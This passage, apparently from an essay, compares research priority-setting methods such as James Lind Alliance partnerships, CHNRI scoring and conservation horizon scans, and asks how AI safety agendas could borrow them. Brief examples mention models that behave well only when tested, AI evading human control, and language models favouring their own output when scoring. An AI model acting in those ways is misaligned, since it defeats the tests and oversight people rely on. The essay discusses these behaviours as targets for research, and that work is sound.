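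There is little evidence on the method itself. *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues, 2020) notes that publications mostly report a partnership's results and seldom examine how it reached them. So it is unclear how much of the 12 to 18 months is necessary. Crowe describes an Australian workshop on chronic kidney disease that tried to complete the process in a day. Some people at the 2015 meeting welcomed this approach, while others doubted anyone would take it seriously.

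### Who uses AI safety research

Anyone copying this model for AI safety would first have to decide which groups correspond to the patients and clinicians. At least five groups use the research or are affected by its results, and they face different decisions.

| User | Decision | A question they might submit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team at an AI developer | Whether to release a model | Would our tests reveal a model that behaves well only during tests? |
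| Outside evaluator | How far to trust a test result | How much more could the model do with better tools? |
| Regulator | What evidence to demand from companies | Which test results predict harm after release? |
| Deployer, such as a hospital or bank | Where to use a system and how closely to supervise it | How can our staff tell when it is wrong? |
| Affected person | Whether to rely on a system or challenge its output | How can I find out why it rejected my claim? |

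The safety team's members are the closest match to clinicians, because they have to act on whatever evidence exists. But many are also researchers, and all work for a company with a commercial interest. Copying the Alliance's rule strictly would exclude the people most likely to apply the research. One compromise, based on the exception for practising clinicians, would be to let people who test, approve or monitor real systems vote after declaring their interests, while people who only do research could advise.

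Declarations would not remove the commercial interest, since a company's staff might favour research that helps it release products sooner. Tallying each group's choices separately would make such a preference visible and limit its weight, but the organisers would have to decide how to divide participants into groups. Developers' staff would hold a fifth of the influence as one of five equally weighted groups, but a third if the organisers counted engineers and policy staff separately, making them two of six.

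Affected people would be the hardest to recruit. Many do not know that an AI system played a part in a decision about them, and few belong to an organisation that could pass on a survey. The pressure ulcer partnership faced a similar problem, because no patient group for the condition existed when the partnership started.

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues differs greatly from this model because researchers were invited based on their publications in the areas they would rate. This is a good way to find people who can judge whether a line of research is feasible, but a weaker way to learn what a regulator or a hospital needs to know. Gekker and colleagues and Saeri and colleagues both included people from government and industry, but neither gave people affected by AI systems a separate vote.

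### Steps that AI safety could copy

The check for existing answers is the most useful step to borrow. Gekker and colleagues counted existing efforts on each project, which shows how crowded a topic is but not whether anyone has solved the problem. O'Brien and colleagues asked about whole areas, and an area such as interpreting a model's internal workings is never fully answered. The organisers would need narrower questions, such as whether a method that detects sabotage by small models still works on larger ones. They could then label each question as answered, partly answered or open, as Hudson and colleagues did.

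The search rules would have to change for AI safety. A three-year-old review would cover models that developers have since replaced, so limiting reviews to the past six to twelve months makes more sense. Many questions will have no systematic review, so the searchers would have to read individual papers and company reports and note whether a second team has confirmed each result. They should also ask developers about unpublished work, since a company that cannot share its findings might still be willing to say it has studied the question.

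Hudson and colleagues searched for reviews in May 2024 and presented their list in February 2025. A nine-month gap may do little harm in end-of-life care, but the organisers of an AI safety partnership should repeat the search just before they publish.

The opening survey would also transfer easily. An evaluator could describe the last time they had to sign off a test without knowing what the score meant, and a hospital manager could describe an error that nobody caught. Such accounts may reveal problems missing from a list compiled from the literature. The public spreadsheet takes little effort to copy too, and would let a researcher trace a broad priority back to the incident that prompted it.

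Voting is harder to transfer because lay participants could not judge some technical questions, however clearly they were worded. These include which of two techniques for reading a model's internal workings is more promising, whether a result from a small model will hold for a larger one, and whether a mathematical safety guarantee rests on realistic assumptions. Participants could judge which harms matter most to them, what rate of errors they would accept and what explanation they would need after a mistake. It would make sense for users to rank the problems and for researchers then to rate the possible approaches to each one.

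Even this division fails for risks from systems that do not yet exist. A patient's vote is valuable because the patient knows the illness, but neither a hospital manager nor a member of the public has experience of an AI system that can evade human control. They can say how much they want to prevent AI from evading control, but choosing research would depend on technical forecasts that they have no special ability to make.

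## The CHNRI method of scoring research ideas

The CHNRI method is another way to divide the work between experts and lay people. Experts propose research ideas and score them against set criteria. Patients, members of the public and other outsiders can then say how much each criterion matters, without judging the science. The method takes its name from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which began developing it in 2005 with money from the World Bank. Igor Rudan of the University of Edinburgh led the work.

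### From the funders' aims to a ranked list

Rudan, Gibson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments* (2008). A small team representing the funders first sets the context: whom the research should help, which health problem it should reduce, where, by when, and how much risk the funders will accept. A funder could, for example, put everything into one expensive vaccine project or spread the money over many safer studies. The team also chooses the criteria for scoring research ideas.

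Experts then send in ideas, usually a few each. The organisers merge duplicates and reword the rest to make clear what knowledge each idea would produce and how that knowledge might reduce disease. They also try to keep the ideas at a similar level of detail. In the fourth part of the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan (2016) distinguishes whole research fields, programmes of about five years, and questions narrow enough for a single paper. Mixing these levels would make the scores hard to compare, since almost any field contains something worth doing.

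The five standard criteria cover a research idea from the study itself to its effect on people. The last column of the table shows how an AI safety exercise might adapt them.

| Criterion | What experts judge in health research | Possible version for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Whether a feasible and ethical study could answer the question | Whether researchers could settle it with the models and computing power they can get |
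| Effectiveness | Whether the resulting treatment or programme would work | Whether the resulting safeguard would work |
| Deliverability | Whether health services could afford, deliver and sustain it | Whether developers could adopt it at a bearable cost |
| Maximum potential for disease burden reduction | How much disease it could remove at best | How much harm it could prevent at best |
| Effect on equity | Whether it would help disadvantaged people | Whether it would protect people with little say over AI systems |

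Each expert scores the ideas alone, entering 1 if they agree that an idea meets a criterion, 0 if they disagree, and 0.5 if they know the subject but cannot decide. They leave a blank if they do not know enough to judge. The original procedure has three questions for each of five criteria, or 15 answers per idea. A 2024 exercise on pandemics, described below, used one question per criterion, but with 163 ideas, a full set was still 815 answers per expert.

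The organisers calculate two kinds of score from these answers, both usually written as percentages:

criterion score = sum of the answers given ÷ number of answers given

research priority score = sum of the criterion scores ÷ number of criteria

Outside stakeholders may then adjust the result. Each of them divides an imaginary $100 among the criteria, and the average amounts become weights:

weighted research priority score = sum of (weight × criterion score) ÷ sum of the weights

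Stakeholders can also set a threshold, which is a minimum score on a criterion. An idea that scores below it is excluded, however well it scores on the other criteria.

The organisers should also report how far the experts agreed. Rudan, Gibson and colleagues suggested the kappa statistic for this, but warned that it becomes extremely complicated with more than two scorers. Many organisers have instead used average expert agreement, which relies on the most common answer:

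average expert agreement = the average, over all criteria, of (number of experts who gave the most common answer ÷ number who answered)

This measure ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. In *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a measure based on entropy, which describes how widely the answers are spread. If p₁, p₀.₅ and p₀ are the shares of experts who answered 1, 0.5 and 0, then:

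agreement on a criterion = exp(p₁ ln p₁ + p₀.₅ ln p₀.₅ + p₀ ln p₀)

The sum in brackets is the negative of the entropy, and an answer that nobody gave adds nothing to it. The result is 1 if all the experts give the same answer, 1/2 if they split evenly between two answers, and 1/3 if they split evenly among all three. The organisers average the results over the criteria, as with the older measure.

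### A worked example

Suppose five experts score two AI safety ideas on three criteria. Idea A is to test whether an existing monitoring tool still catches misbehaviour by newer models. Idea B is to find a way to read a model's goals from its internal workings. The answers below are invented, and a dash marks an answer left blank.

| Idea and criterion | Answers | Criterion score | Share giving the most common answer | Entropy-based agreement |
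|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answerability | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, deliverability | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, – | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| A, maximum impact | 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 0 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| B, answerability | 0, 0.5, 1, 0, – | 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| B, deliverability | 1, 0, 1, 0, – | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, maximum impact | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.61 |

Without weights, the monitoring test wins:

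A = (100 + 87.5 + 30) ÷ 3 = 72.5%

B = (37.5 + 50 + 90) ÷ 3 = 59.2%

Now suppose stakeholders give $20 each to answerability and deliverability and $60 to impact. The order reverses:

A = (20 × 100 + 20 × 87.5 + 60 × 30) ÷ 100 = 55.5%

B = (20 × 37.5 + 20 × 50 + 60 × 90) ÷ 100 = 71.5%

A threshold of 40% for answerability would then remove B. Scores also depend on how the organisers treat blanks. If they counted the fifth expert's blank on B's deliverability as a 0, that score would fall from 50% to 40% because one person did not know the subject.

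Average expert agreement is 0.78 for A and 0.60 for B, while the entropy-based figures are 0.65 and 0.49. In the first two rows for B, half of those who answered chose the most common answer, but the entropy-based measure is lower for answerability because the other half disagreed among themselves. This measure ignores how far apart the answers are. An even split between 1 and 0 gives 0.50, and so does an even split between 1 and 0.5, which is a much milder disagreement.

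Both measures also tend to rise with the score. Song and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between priority and agreement, and count the high agreement on their top ideas as a strength. Much of this correlation follows from how the scores are calculated, because an idea can reach 86%, their highest score, only if most answers are 1.

### Averaging compared with multiplying

Rudan and colleagues say that organisers can treat the five criteria as equally important because research must meet all of them to reduce disease. But that is a reason to multiply the scores, as Glasziou and Chalmers did with their three sources of waste, rather than average them. An idea that scores 100% on four criteria and 0% on the fifth averages 80%, which would have tied for tenth place in the pandemic exercise. Yet if the 0% is for answerability, the research cannot succeed. The method uses thresholds to guard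 against this, but they depend on a step that most organisers skip.

The IAPS survey multiplied its two ratings, importance and tractability. In the invented example, if maximum impact stands in for importance and answerability for tractability, multiplying the scores instead of averaging them changes which of two ideas ranks higher. The monitoring test has a slightly higher average than reading a model's goals (65% versus 64%) but a lower product (0.30 versus 0.34). Multiplying also penalizes hopeless projects, but less than it might seem, because the survey's scale starts at 1. An area that everyone rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability would still get 5 points out of 25.

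Another difference is that IAPS respondents could agree or strongly agree, while a CHNRI score mainly shows what share of the experts said yes. An idea that everyone expects to help a little can therefore outscore one that half the experts expect to be decisive. The 2008 procedure partly deals with this by asking whether an idea could remove at least 5%, 10% or 15% of the disease burden, but it doesn't distinguish between reductions above 15%. This is a serious weakness for AI safety, where the worst risks could be many times larger than the others, so the organisers should add higher thresholds.

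O'Brien and colleagues specified a budget and a period in their tractability statement. The standard CHNRI criteria leave out the cost of the research, so a cheap survey can outrank a large programme simply because it is easier to finish. However, the 105 areas O'Brien and colleagues used were mostly whole fields, and respondents could suggest missing areas only after rating the others in a category, too late for anyone else to rate the additions. An AI safety exercise could combine the strengths of both methods by first collecting ideas for specific projects and then asking whether each would succeed with a stated budget.

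### How people have used and changed the method

The seventh part of the series, by Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), reviews the first 50 published exercises, which appeared between 2007 and 2016. More than 3,000 experts submitted about 10,000 ideas, and slightly over half of these were redundant. The organisers put 4,282 ideas to the scorers, an average of 86 per exercise. Each exercise had 48 scorers on average, which is within the range of 45 to 55 at which rankings settle, according to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025).

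By 2025, researchers had published more than 200 CHNRI exercises, which vary greatly in size. Six experts scored 63 ideas in the first one, on child health in South Africa, while 893 took part in the scoring for a national exercise in India. A few teams have used the method outside medicine, for example to compare ideas for education research in poorer countries. The method's spread is good evidence that it is cheap and easy to adapt, but it does not show that the highest-scoring ideas were the best.

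Only about a third of the first 50 exercises kept the original five criteria. Some used as few as three, and one used 13. The most common additions were feasibility, acceptability, low cost and sustainability, which each appeared in 11 exercises. Rudan and colleagues encourage such changes, and an AI safety team would need to make them. But when the criteria differ, a score of 80% in one exercise doesn't mean the same thing as 80% in another.

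The biggest departure from the design is that 37 of the 50 exercises involved no outside stakeholders, which makes them simply surveys of experts. In *Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level*, Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2019) tried to make stakeholder involvement easier by collecting weights from the public that other exercises could use. They recruited 1,051 people in 73 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate the importance of 15 criteria on a scale up to 5.

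The five standard criteria all had average ratings between 4.32 and 4.42. Weights proportional to these ratings would differ by little more than 2% and would hardly change any ranking. People can rate every criterion as important, but dividing $100 among the criteria makes them choose. Ratings of some other criteria varied by region. For example, respect for local beliefs and customs averaged 3.64 in South Asia and 2.70 in Europe and Central Asia.

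Funders may want something different again, since those at a 2009 meeting often disagreed with researchers about which ideas were attractive.

### Why short time horizons favour delivery research

Rudan sorts health research into four types. Description measures a problem and its causes, delivery finds better ways to use existing treatments, development improves those treatments, and discovery looks for new ones. In the first 50 CHNRI exercises, delivery research often ranked highest, especially for poorer countries.

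The time horizon is part of the reason. Thirty-seven of the 50 exercises counted benefits expected within ten years, ten used a shorter period and three a longer one. A study of how to get an existing vaccine to more children starts with a product that already works, so experts can confidently answer yes on effectiveness. A new vaccine has to succeed in the laboratory, pass trials and reach patients within ten years. An expert who thinks this will take 20 years can reasonably enter 0 for its effect on disease, even if the eventual benefit would be enormous.

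Delivery research also deserved to score well in many of these exercises, because effective treatments existed but were not reaching people. But when a problem was poorly understood, experts ranked descriptive research first. Discovery research scored well when the exercise looked more than ten years ahead and hardly any effective treatment existed, as with dementia.

The IAPS survey used a much shorter horizon of two years. O'Brien and colleagues list eight areas that respondents rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over that period. These include security engineering and work on a deep understanding of models, such as extracting knowledge that a model has but does not output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, multi-year programmes for these areas.

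A short horizon can still be the right choice for AI safety. If a dangerous system may arrive in three years, a safeguard that takes ten to develop will come too late. But experts disagree about when such systems will arrive, and a scorer's own forecast would affect every answer they give. The organisers could ask for two sets of scores, one for benefits within two years and one for benefits within ten, and publish both rankings. Ideas that do well on both would be safer choices for a funder who does not know which forecast to believe.

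### Whether collective optimism predicts value

Rudan describes the scores as a measure of "collective optimism" among experts. The scores are useful for choosing research only if the ideas experts are optimistic about tend to turn out better. The method's originators tested a related claim, that groups know more than individuals, in the fifth part of the series (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016). They gave second-year medical students ten numerical questions on each of three subjects: their first-year course, general knowledge and astronomy. They then ranked each student's answers, along with the group's median and mean answers, by total error, smallest first.

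| Subject | Rank of the median | Rank of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medicine | 35th of 168 | 127th of 168 |
| General knowledge | 21st of 176 | 164th of 176 |
| Astronomy | 12th of 171 | 164th of 171 |

The median guess was more accurate than most individual guesses each time. The mean did badly because a few students made enormous guesses. This is less of a problem for CHNRI scores, which are also means, because nobody can enter more than 1.

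The median can beat most individuals and still be far from the truth. It ranked highest in astronomy, the subject the students knew least about, because their individual answers were even worse. The median estimate of the distance to the star Sirius was 6,900 light years instead of 9. In medicine, the median for the number of letters in the human genome was about 24 million, while the true figure is about 3 billion. The medical ranking is also less reliable than the other two, because the answer key gave 5 million red blood cells per millilitre of blood, which is roughly the number in a microlitre.

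In another test, closer to CHNRI scoring, the researchers showed 122 students 20 pairs of celebrities and asked whether one was older than the other. The majority judged 18 pairs correctly when everyone had to answer yes or no, and 19 when students could also say they were unsure or leave the answer blank. One extra pair is weak support for the CHNRI answer codes, and Rudan and colleagues accept that the difference may be due to chance.

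Rudan's 2025 history gives a more favourable account. It describes the students as experts in a specific area and reports that their average answers became less accurate outside it, but in the original results the median's total error was 725 in medicine and only 38 in general knowledge. The history also concludes that adding non-experts makes a group's predictions less accurate, but the experiment never compared an expert group with a mixed one.

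The larger gap is between knowing facts and forecasting the results of research. Averaging cancels out errors in different directions, but not a mistake that everyone shares. The students' median estimate of the number of human genes was 38,000, when the correct number was 23,000, because their earlier textbooks had put it at about 40,000. AI safety researchers also read many of the same papers, so a mistaken assumption about how future systems will work could affect most of a panel.

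Rudan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can objectively check whether a CHNRI ranking is valid. Funders rarely pay for low-ranked ideas, so there are few results to compare with those of the top-ranked ones. AI safety could test its rankings better at modest cost, because some of its experiments take only weeks or months. Organisers could ask panel members to forecast the results of studies already under way, then see whether the group's forecasts beat those of its individual members. A funder could also support a few randomly chosen ideas from the middle of the list and have reviewers judge all the results without knowing the original ranks.

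### Language models as proposers and scorers

Song and colleagues ran the 2024 pandemic exercise for the International Society of Global Health. They wrote to nearly 1,000 members and affiliates, and 42 people scored the final list of 163 ideas. Scores ranged from 32% to 86%. The top idea was to find ways of producing more vaccines and medicines in low- and middle-income countries. In the published scores for each criterion, a study of whether WHO's pandemic preparedness checklist is useful in these countries ranked third for feasibility, though it was 117th overall.

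The team also gave ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, a single prompt asking for the greatest research priorities in order of importance, and it returned 14. Vaccines came first on both lists, but ChatGPT's item was about developing vaccines and approving them faster, while the experts' was about where to make them. Better surveillance came third on both. Supply chains appeared four times in the experts' top 20 and came ninth on ChatGPT's list. Song and colleagues describe economic and social impact analysis as the one priority that ChatGPT ranked highly and the experts' top 20 lacked, although ChatGPT ranked it last of the 14.

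Song and colleagues say that ChatGPT's output helped confirm the experts' priorities. This is weak confirmation, because ChatGPT's training text includes the published views of such experts. Broad headings are also easy to match with specific ideas, and the researchers did the matching themselves.

WHO's exercise on traditional medicine compared experts' priorities with lists from newer language models. In *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine*, Ahn, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that 34 experts scored 157 ideas and ranked the effect of traditional medicine on blood sugar and diabetes first, with a score of 90%. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Grok 3 for their top ten priorities. Like the experts' list, the models' lists covered safety and whether treatments work, but they emphasized research capacity, policy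 and health systems more.

The choice of AI tool can affect which research priorities are generated. *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools* (Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan, 2026) compared the priorities that five tools produced for improving the treatment of cancer, COVID-19, HIV and Alzheimer's disease. On a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, Gemini's output was very close to that of the other tools, while DeepSeek's and Perplexity's differed most. Such a measure can show that two lists cover different topics, but not which list is better.

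These three studies tested models on proposing priorities. Neither Song and colleagues nor Ahn and colleagues had a model score the experts' ideas one by one, which would be a more direct test. A model that both proposed and scored ideas could score its own too highly. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), that models preferred their own output to better human work. People may have a similar bias, and in the WHO exercise 25 of the 34 scorers had also proposed ideas.

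An AI safety exercise could use models to look for gaps in the list of ideas before the experts score it. The organisers should rewrite all the ideas in one style and hide who or what proposed them, so that neither people nor models can easily recognise their own. They should also report the models' scores separately. Fifty runs of one model are not independent opinions, and adding them to the answers of 50 experts would give that model half the influence on the result. The models would also be scoring research into their own weaknesses, or those of competing products.

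## Horizon scans and question lists in conservation science

James Lind Alliance partnerships and CHNRI exercises start from what their participants already want studied. A horizon scan is instead a search for little-known issues that could become important, which experts score and narrow to a short list. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, has led a yearly scan of threats and opportunities for the world's wildlife since 2009.

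A surprise over biofuels prompted the first horizon scan. In 2006 US President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce these fuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. In *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), Sutherland and Ockendon recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought conservationists might have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking for it.

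### From 96 issues to 15

In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the seventeenth scan, which looked five to ten years ahead. Its panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted an estimated 700 people, and each member submitted two to five issues, for a total of 96. The organisers removed six out-of-scope issues and merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 88.

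Each panel member then gave every issue a single score that combined novelty and likely impact. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines 1 as well known, or little known but unlikely to have substantial effects, and 1,000 as little known and likely to have substantial effects. Readers therefore can't tell from a low score whether the scorer thought the issue was well known or unlikely to have much effect, whereas the CHNRI method scores each criterion separately.

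The organisers converted each person's scores into ranks, because some people use the whole scale and others only part of it. They also asked who had already heard of each issue. Three high-ranking issues counted as too well known because more than 55% of the panel had heard of them. Panel members could ask to keep a well-known or low-ranked issue if they thought it significant enough, and they kept one this way. The shortlist had 35 issues.

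Before the workshop in September 2025, every panel member investigated four or five shortlisted issues that other people had submitted. The panel discussed the issues one by one, and members rescored each issue after discussing it. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the published list. One was the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave behind, which may amount to 2,900 km for every kilometre of the front line in Ukraine. Another was the effect of weight-loss drugs on farmland, since eating less beef reduces the need for pasture.

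Sutherland and colleagues deliberately left some of the biggest current problems off the list. They excluded recent cuts to conservation funding, for example, because these were already happening and widely discussed. A horizon scan is therefore not a ranking of the most important issues.

### Safeguards and cost

Panel members do not know who submitted which issue, so they cannot favour a well-known colleague's idea. As in the nominal group technique, they record their views alone before any discussion. The second scoring is also private, although by then everyone has heard the others' arguments.

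The assigned critics check whether an issue is new and whether the evidence supports it. With 26 people taking four or five issues each, every shortlisted issue had about three or four critics. The organisers usually choose critics who are not experts on the subject, because non-experts have fewer preconceptions and the experts will speak up anyway.

Other safeguards deal with the scoring. Panel members receive the long list in one of three orders, so that the same issues do not always come last, when people are tired. The organisers also switched from mean to median ranks to limit the effect of extreme opinions. If five people rank an issue 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 80th, its mean rank is 19.6 but its median rank is 5. Using the median has a drawback when the aim is to find neglected issues, because one person who sees a danger the others miss cannot get it onto the list without persuading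 them.

While preparing for the 2026 panel's workshop, the organisers found that two issues had been written with generative AI. The panel examined these more strictly, and neither reached the final 15.

Sutherland and Ockendon gave the scan's total annual budget as only £9,000 in 2019, and said that the organisers often spent less. This figure can hardly include the value of the panel's time, or the time of the hundreds of people it consults.

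### Lists of important questions

Conservation scientists also compile lists of important research questions, often 100 per list. The first such list, in 2006, covered ecological questions relevant to British policy, and a list for global conservation followed in 2009. *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation* (Kark, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) compares these lists with horizon scans. A question list contains the questions whose answers would most help conservation policy, so familiar problems belong on it. A horizon scan covers issues that get too little attention now but could matter later, and the right response to one may be to monitor it instead of funding a study.

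The two kinds of exercise also produce different topics. The table compares the topics in the 2009 list of 100 global questions with those in the first global scan. An item can count towards several topics.

| Topic | Share of the 100 questions | Share of the 15 scan issues |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 20% | 47% |
| Oceans and coasts | 11% | 53% |
| Politics and policy | 26% | 7% |
| Benefits people get from ecosystems | 18% | 0% |

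Across ten categories, the correlation between the question list and the scan was 0.46, and it fell to 0.28 for the following year's scan. Both figures are rough because the categories overlap and a scan has only 15 issues. The panels also differed, so some of the gap may be due to who took part.

A project in Israel partly avoids this problem, because one panel of 26 people produced both kinds of list. The correlation was higher, at 0.71, yet climate change still accounted for only 4% of the questions but 25% of the scan topics (just two of the eight).

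Combining the exercises weakened the horizon scan. Submitting a scan topic was optional, and the organisers received only 35 topics, compared with 238 questions. Before the workshop, 19 people voted on the questions and 10 on the scan topics. The workshop then ran out of time, so the final vote on the scan took place by email. Organisers who want both a question list and a scan would do better to give the scan its own meeting.

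The Israeli panel also rewrote most of the questions. The organisers had added questions from foreign lists, bringing the total to 301 candidates, and small groups then merged, reworded or replaced them. The final list contained the 45 questions that at least 60% of the panel supported. The process did not link each final question to the original submissions, as a James Lind Alliance partnership does, so it is hard to tell how much the public submissions influenced the list.

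Jucker and colleagues (2018) published the first check on progress with the 100 global questions, *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*. They used a questionnaire to judge how relevant each question was and counted the review articles that addressed it. Some highly relevant questions, including ones about freshwater ecosystems, had attracted few reviews. The number of reviews measures attention, though, and a question can attract many reviews without being answered.

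The newest list compares its questions with funded research from the start. *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources found more than 8,000 research gaps, which an expert panel reduced to 127 questions. An indicative assessment found that existing and planned EU-funded research substantially addresses only 27% of these questions. A funder can use this comparison more easily than a list of questions alone, because it shows where new money would not duplicate existing projects.

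### How the first scan's issues turned out

Sutherland, Clout and colleagues (2010) published the first scan as *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed how its 15 issues had developed. Five, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

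The reviewers wrote a short account of each issue and tracked how often it appeared in scientific papers and the news. They also used a Delphi-style procedure to score how much its importance had changed. Eight of the nine reviewers had helped write the original scan, so they were largely assessing their own work. Article counts are more independent, but they measure how much people discuss an issue, which can differ from how much it affects wildlife. Synthetic meat, for example, could get years of news coverage before it changed how much land farmers use.

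The results allow a reader to calculate one measure of success but not the other:

hit rate = listed issues that became important ÷ all listed issues

coverage = listed issues that became important ÷ all issues that became important

The hit rate is 33% if only widespread effects count, and 73% if moderate effects count too. The first scan's coverage is unknown because nobody has compiled a list of the important issues it missed. It identified five issues that had widespread effects on conservation during the decade, which would be half of the total if there were ten such new issues and a tenth if there were 50. A fair count would also credit the later scans, since an issue missed in 2009 could have appeared on the list in 2012.

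Even the hit rate is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because any set of plausible issues might contain several that grow in ten years. The candidates the panel rejected would make a good comparison, particularly if new reviewers judged both sets without knowing which issues had made the list. If the rejected issues did just as well, the scoring and discussion would have added little to the original search.

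Publication may also have drawn attention to the issues, which would make the scan look more accurate than it was. A warning that works can instead make a scan look less accurate, because the threat is averted. The scan for 2016 listed unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, and an international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. Someone who counted only the threats that came true would call this a failed prediction, although it may be the best possible outcome. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

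The scan for 2026 includes the Arctic agreement in a look back at 2016. This look back covers only six issues and gives no rule for choosing them, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Another of the six is testosterone in rivers and lakes, and evidence has grown that even low concentrations of such hormones can affect aquatic life.

According to the look-back, artificial superintelligence, another of the 2016 issues, has developed rapidly, as shown by the spread of AI tools for tasks such as identifying species and processing sound recordings. This evidence supports a broader claim about AI in conservation, but these tools are not superintelligence. Organisers who want to check their predictions later should write down in advance what would count as the issue emerging.

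### Twelve organisations and their triggers

A published scan does not tell an organisation what to do. Sutherland, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, therefore asked 12 conservation organisations to assess the first scan's issues for themselves. Representatives consulted colleagues and rated each issue's potential impact on their own organisation's work as minor, moderate or substantial. They also chose one of six levels of urgency:

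1. no plan to follow the issue
2. a response only after major developments
3. tracking without action
4. a need for research or policy work
5. an urgent need for it
6. a commitment to act now

The organisations placed 59% of their ratings in the first three levels. This can be useful, because a small charity that has decided to ignore an issue can spend its time on others.

Each organisation also named triggers, events that would make it raise its rating. The table gives examples. The planned figures show the share of organisations that chose level 4 or above.

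| Issue | Had heard of it | Already involved | Planned involvement | One organisation's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microplastic pollution | 23% | 25% | 25% | High impact on the human food chain |
| Synthetic meat | 46% | 0% | 0% | A large fall in production costs |
| Mobile phones for data collection | 69% | 33% | 75% | An app that gathers records with dates and locations |
| Burying charcoal to store carbon | 85% | 50% | 92% | New subsidies for the practice |
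| Particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight | 54% | 8% | 42% | A government or company starts releasing them |

The awareness figures match fractions of 13 better than fractions of 12, so they may include an extra respondent. They also show that the first scan's issues were less novel than its purpose suggests. More than 55% of respondents had heard of six of the 15 issues, although the current 55% cut-off applies to awareness among the scan's own panel.

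The ratings poorly predicted which issues would grow. Microplastics and synthetic meat were among the five issues with widespread effects by 2019, but few or none of the organisations planned to work on them. This was not necessarily a mistake, since an organisation that protects woodland has little reason to study plastic in the sea. Triggers are useful in such cases because an organisation can set an issue aside and still know when to return to it.

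The representatives could change their ratings after seeing one another's. Plans to act rose by 25 to 50% for eight issues and hardly changed for the other seven. The representatives may have learned from the comparison, or may have felt pressure to keep up with similar organisations. Some answers overlapped because one participant was an alliance whose members included five of the other organisations.

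Some triggers would come too late. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds would reconsider reflective particles once a government or company began releasing them. The UN Environment Programme's conservation monitoring centre would do so once anyone seriously considered the idea, which would give it time to influence the decision. Other triggers were vague. For example, two people could disagree for years about whether artificial life had had a "noticeable" effect on an ecosystem.

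Sutherland and colleagues warn that managers might not provide money or staff even after an issue gets a high rating. Two large global organisations declined to take part because assessing each issue against all their interests was impractical. The process is probably easiest for an organisation with a narrow purpose.

### What a scan would add to AI safety agendas

None of the AI safety exercises described earlier was a horizon scan. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, as the conservation scans do, but asked experts to rate 24 risks fixed in advance. Three of the 15 issues in the conservation scan for 2026 involve AI, but the panel was interested in its effects on nature.

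A fixed list goes out of date. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that new challenges had emerged since their survey closed in March 2025, including some related to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They suggest updating the survey continuously. This would keep the ratings current, but someone would still have to notice new areas and add them. One of their respondents made a similar point about testing models, saying that researchers may be able to detect abilities they already suspect, but that finding unexpected ones could be much harder.

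Experts may not judge an unfamiliar issue properly even when it is on the list. One of the 24 risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues was harm to AI systems themselves. None of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covered AI systems, so the team told experts to adapt the human rights column. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The team left the results out of its main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the risk was unimportant. In a horizon scan, critics would have investigated the issue and the panel would have discussed what it meant before the final scoring.

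A horizon scan would mainly be useful for supplying new entries for the next survey or agenda. It could not replace the existing rankings, because it would exclude concerns that are already well known. These include weapons and cyberattacks, the most common top concern in the Delphi study, chosen by 27% of experts. If the organisers of a survey like O'Brien and colleagues' ran a scan a few months beforehand, respondents could rate the new areas alongside the old ones.

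A horizon scan could cover a much narrower subject than AI safety. For *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*, 18 experts from charities, industry, universities and policy organisations chose ten issues affecting bees and other pollinators. A comparable AI panel might cover only the monitoring of AI agents, and include people who run such systems as well as researchers.

A horizon of five to ten years is too long for a field that moves as fast as AI, so one or two years would be more useful. Novelty is also harder to judge, because a problem unknown to university researchers may be familiar inside an AI company. The organisers could ask company staff and outsiders separately whether they had heard of each issue. A large difference would be worth reporting because it would suggest that companies know something they have not published.

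Publishing an issue can also be dangerous, because describing a little-known way to misuse a model might help someone do it. The conservation organisers dropped one issue from the 2026 scan over ethical concerns. Before it starts, an AI safety panel should agree on who may see such an issue and whom to warn privately.

### A trigger for an AI safety issue

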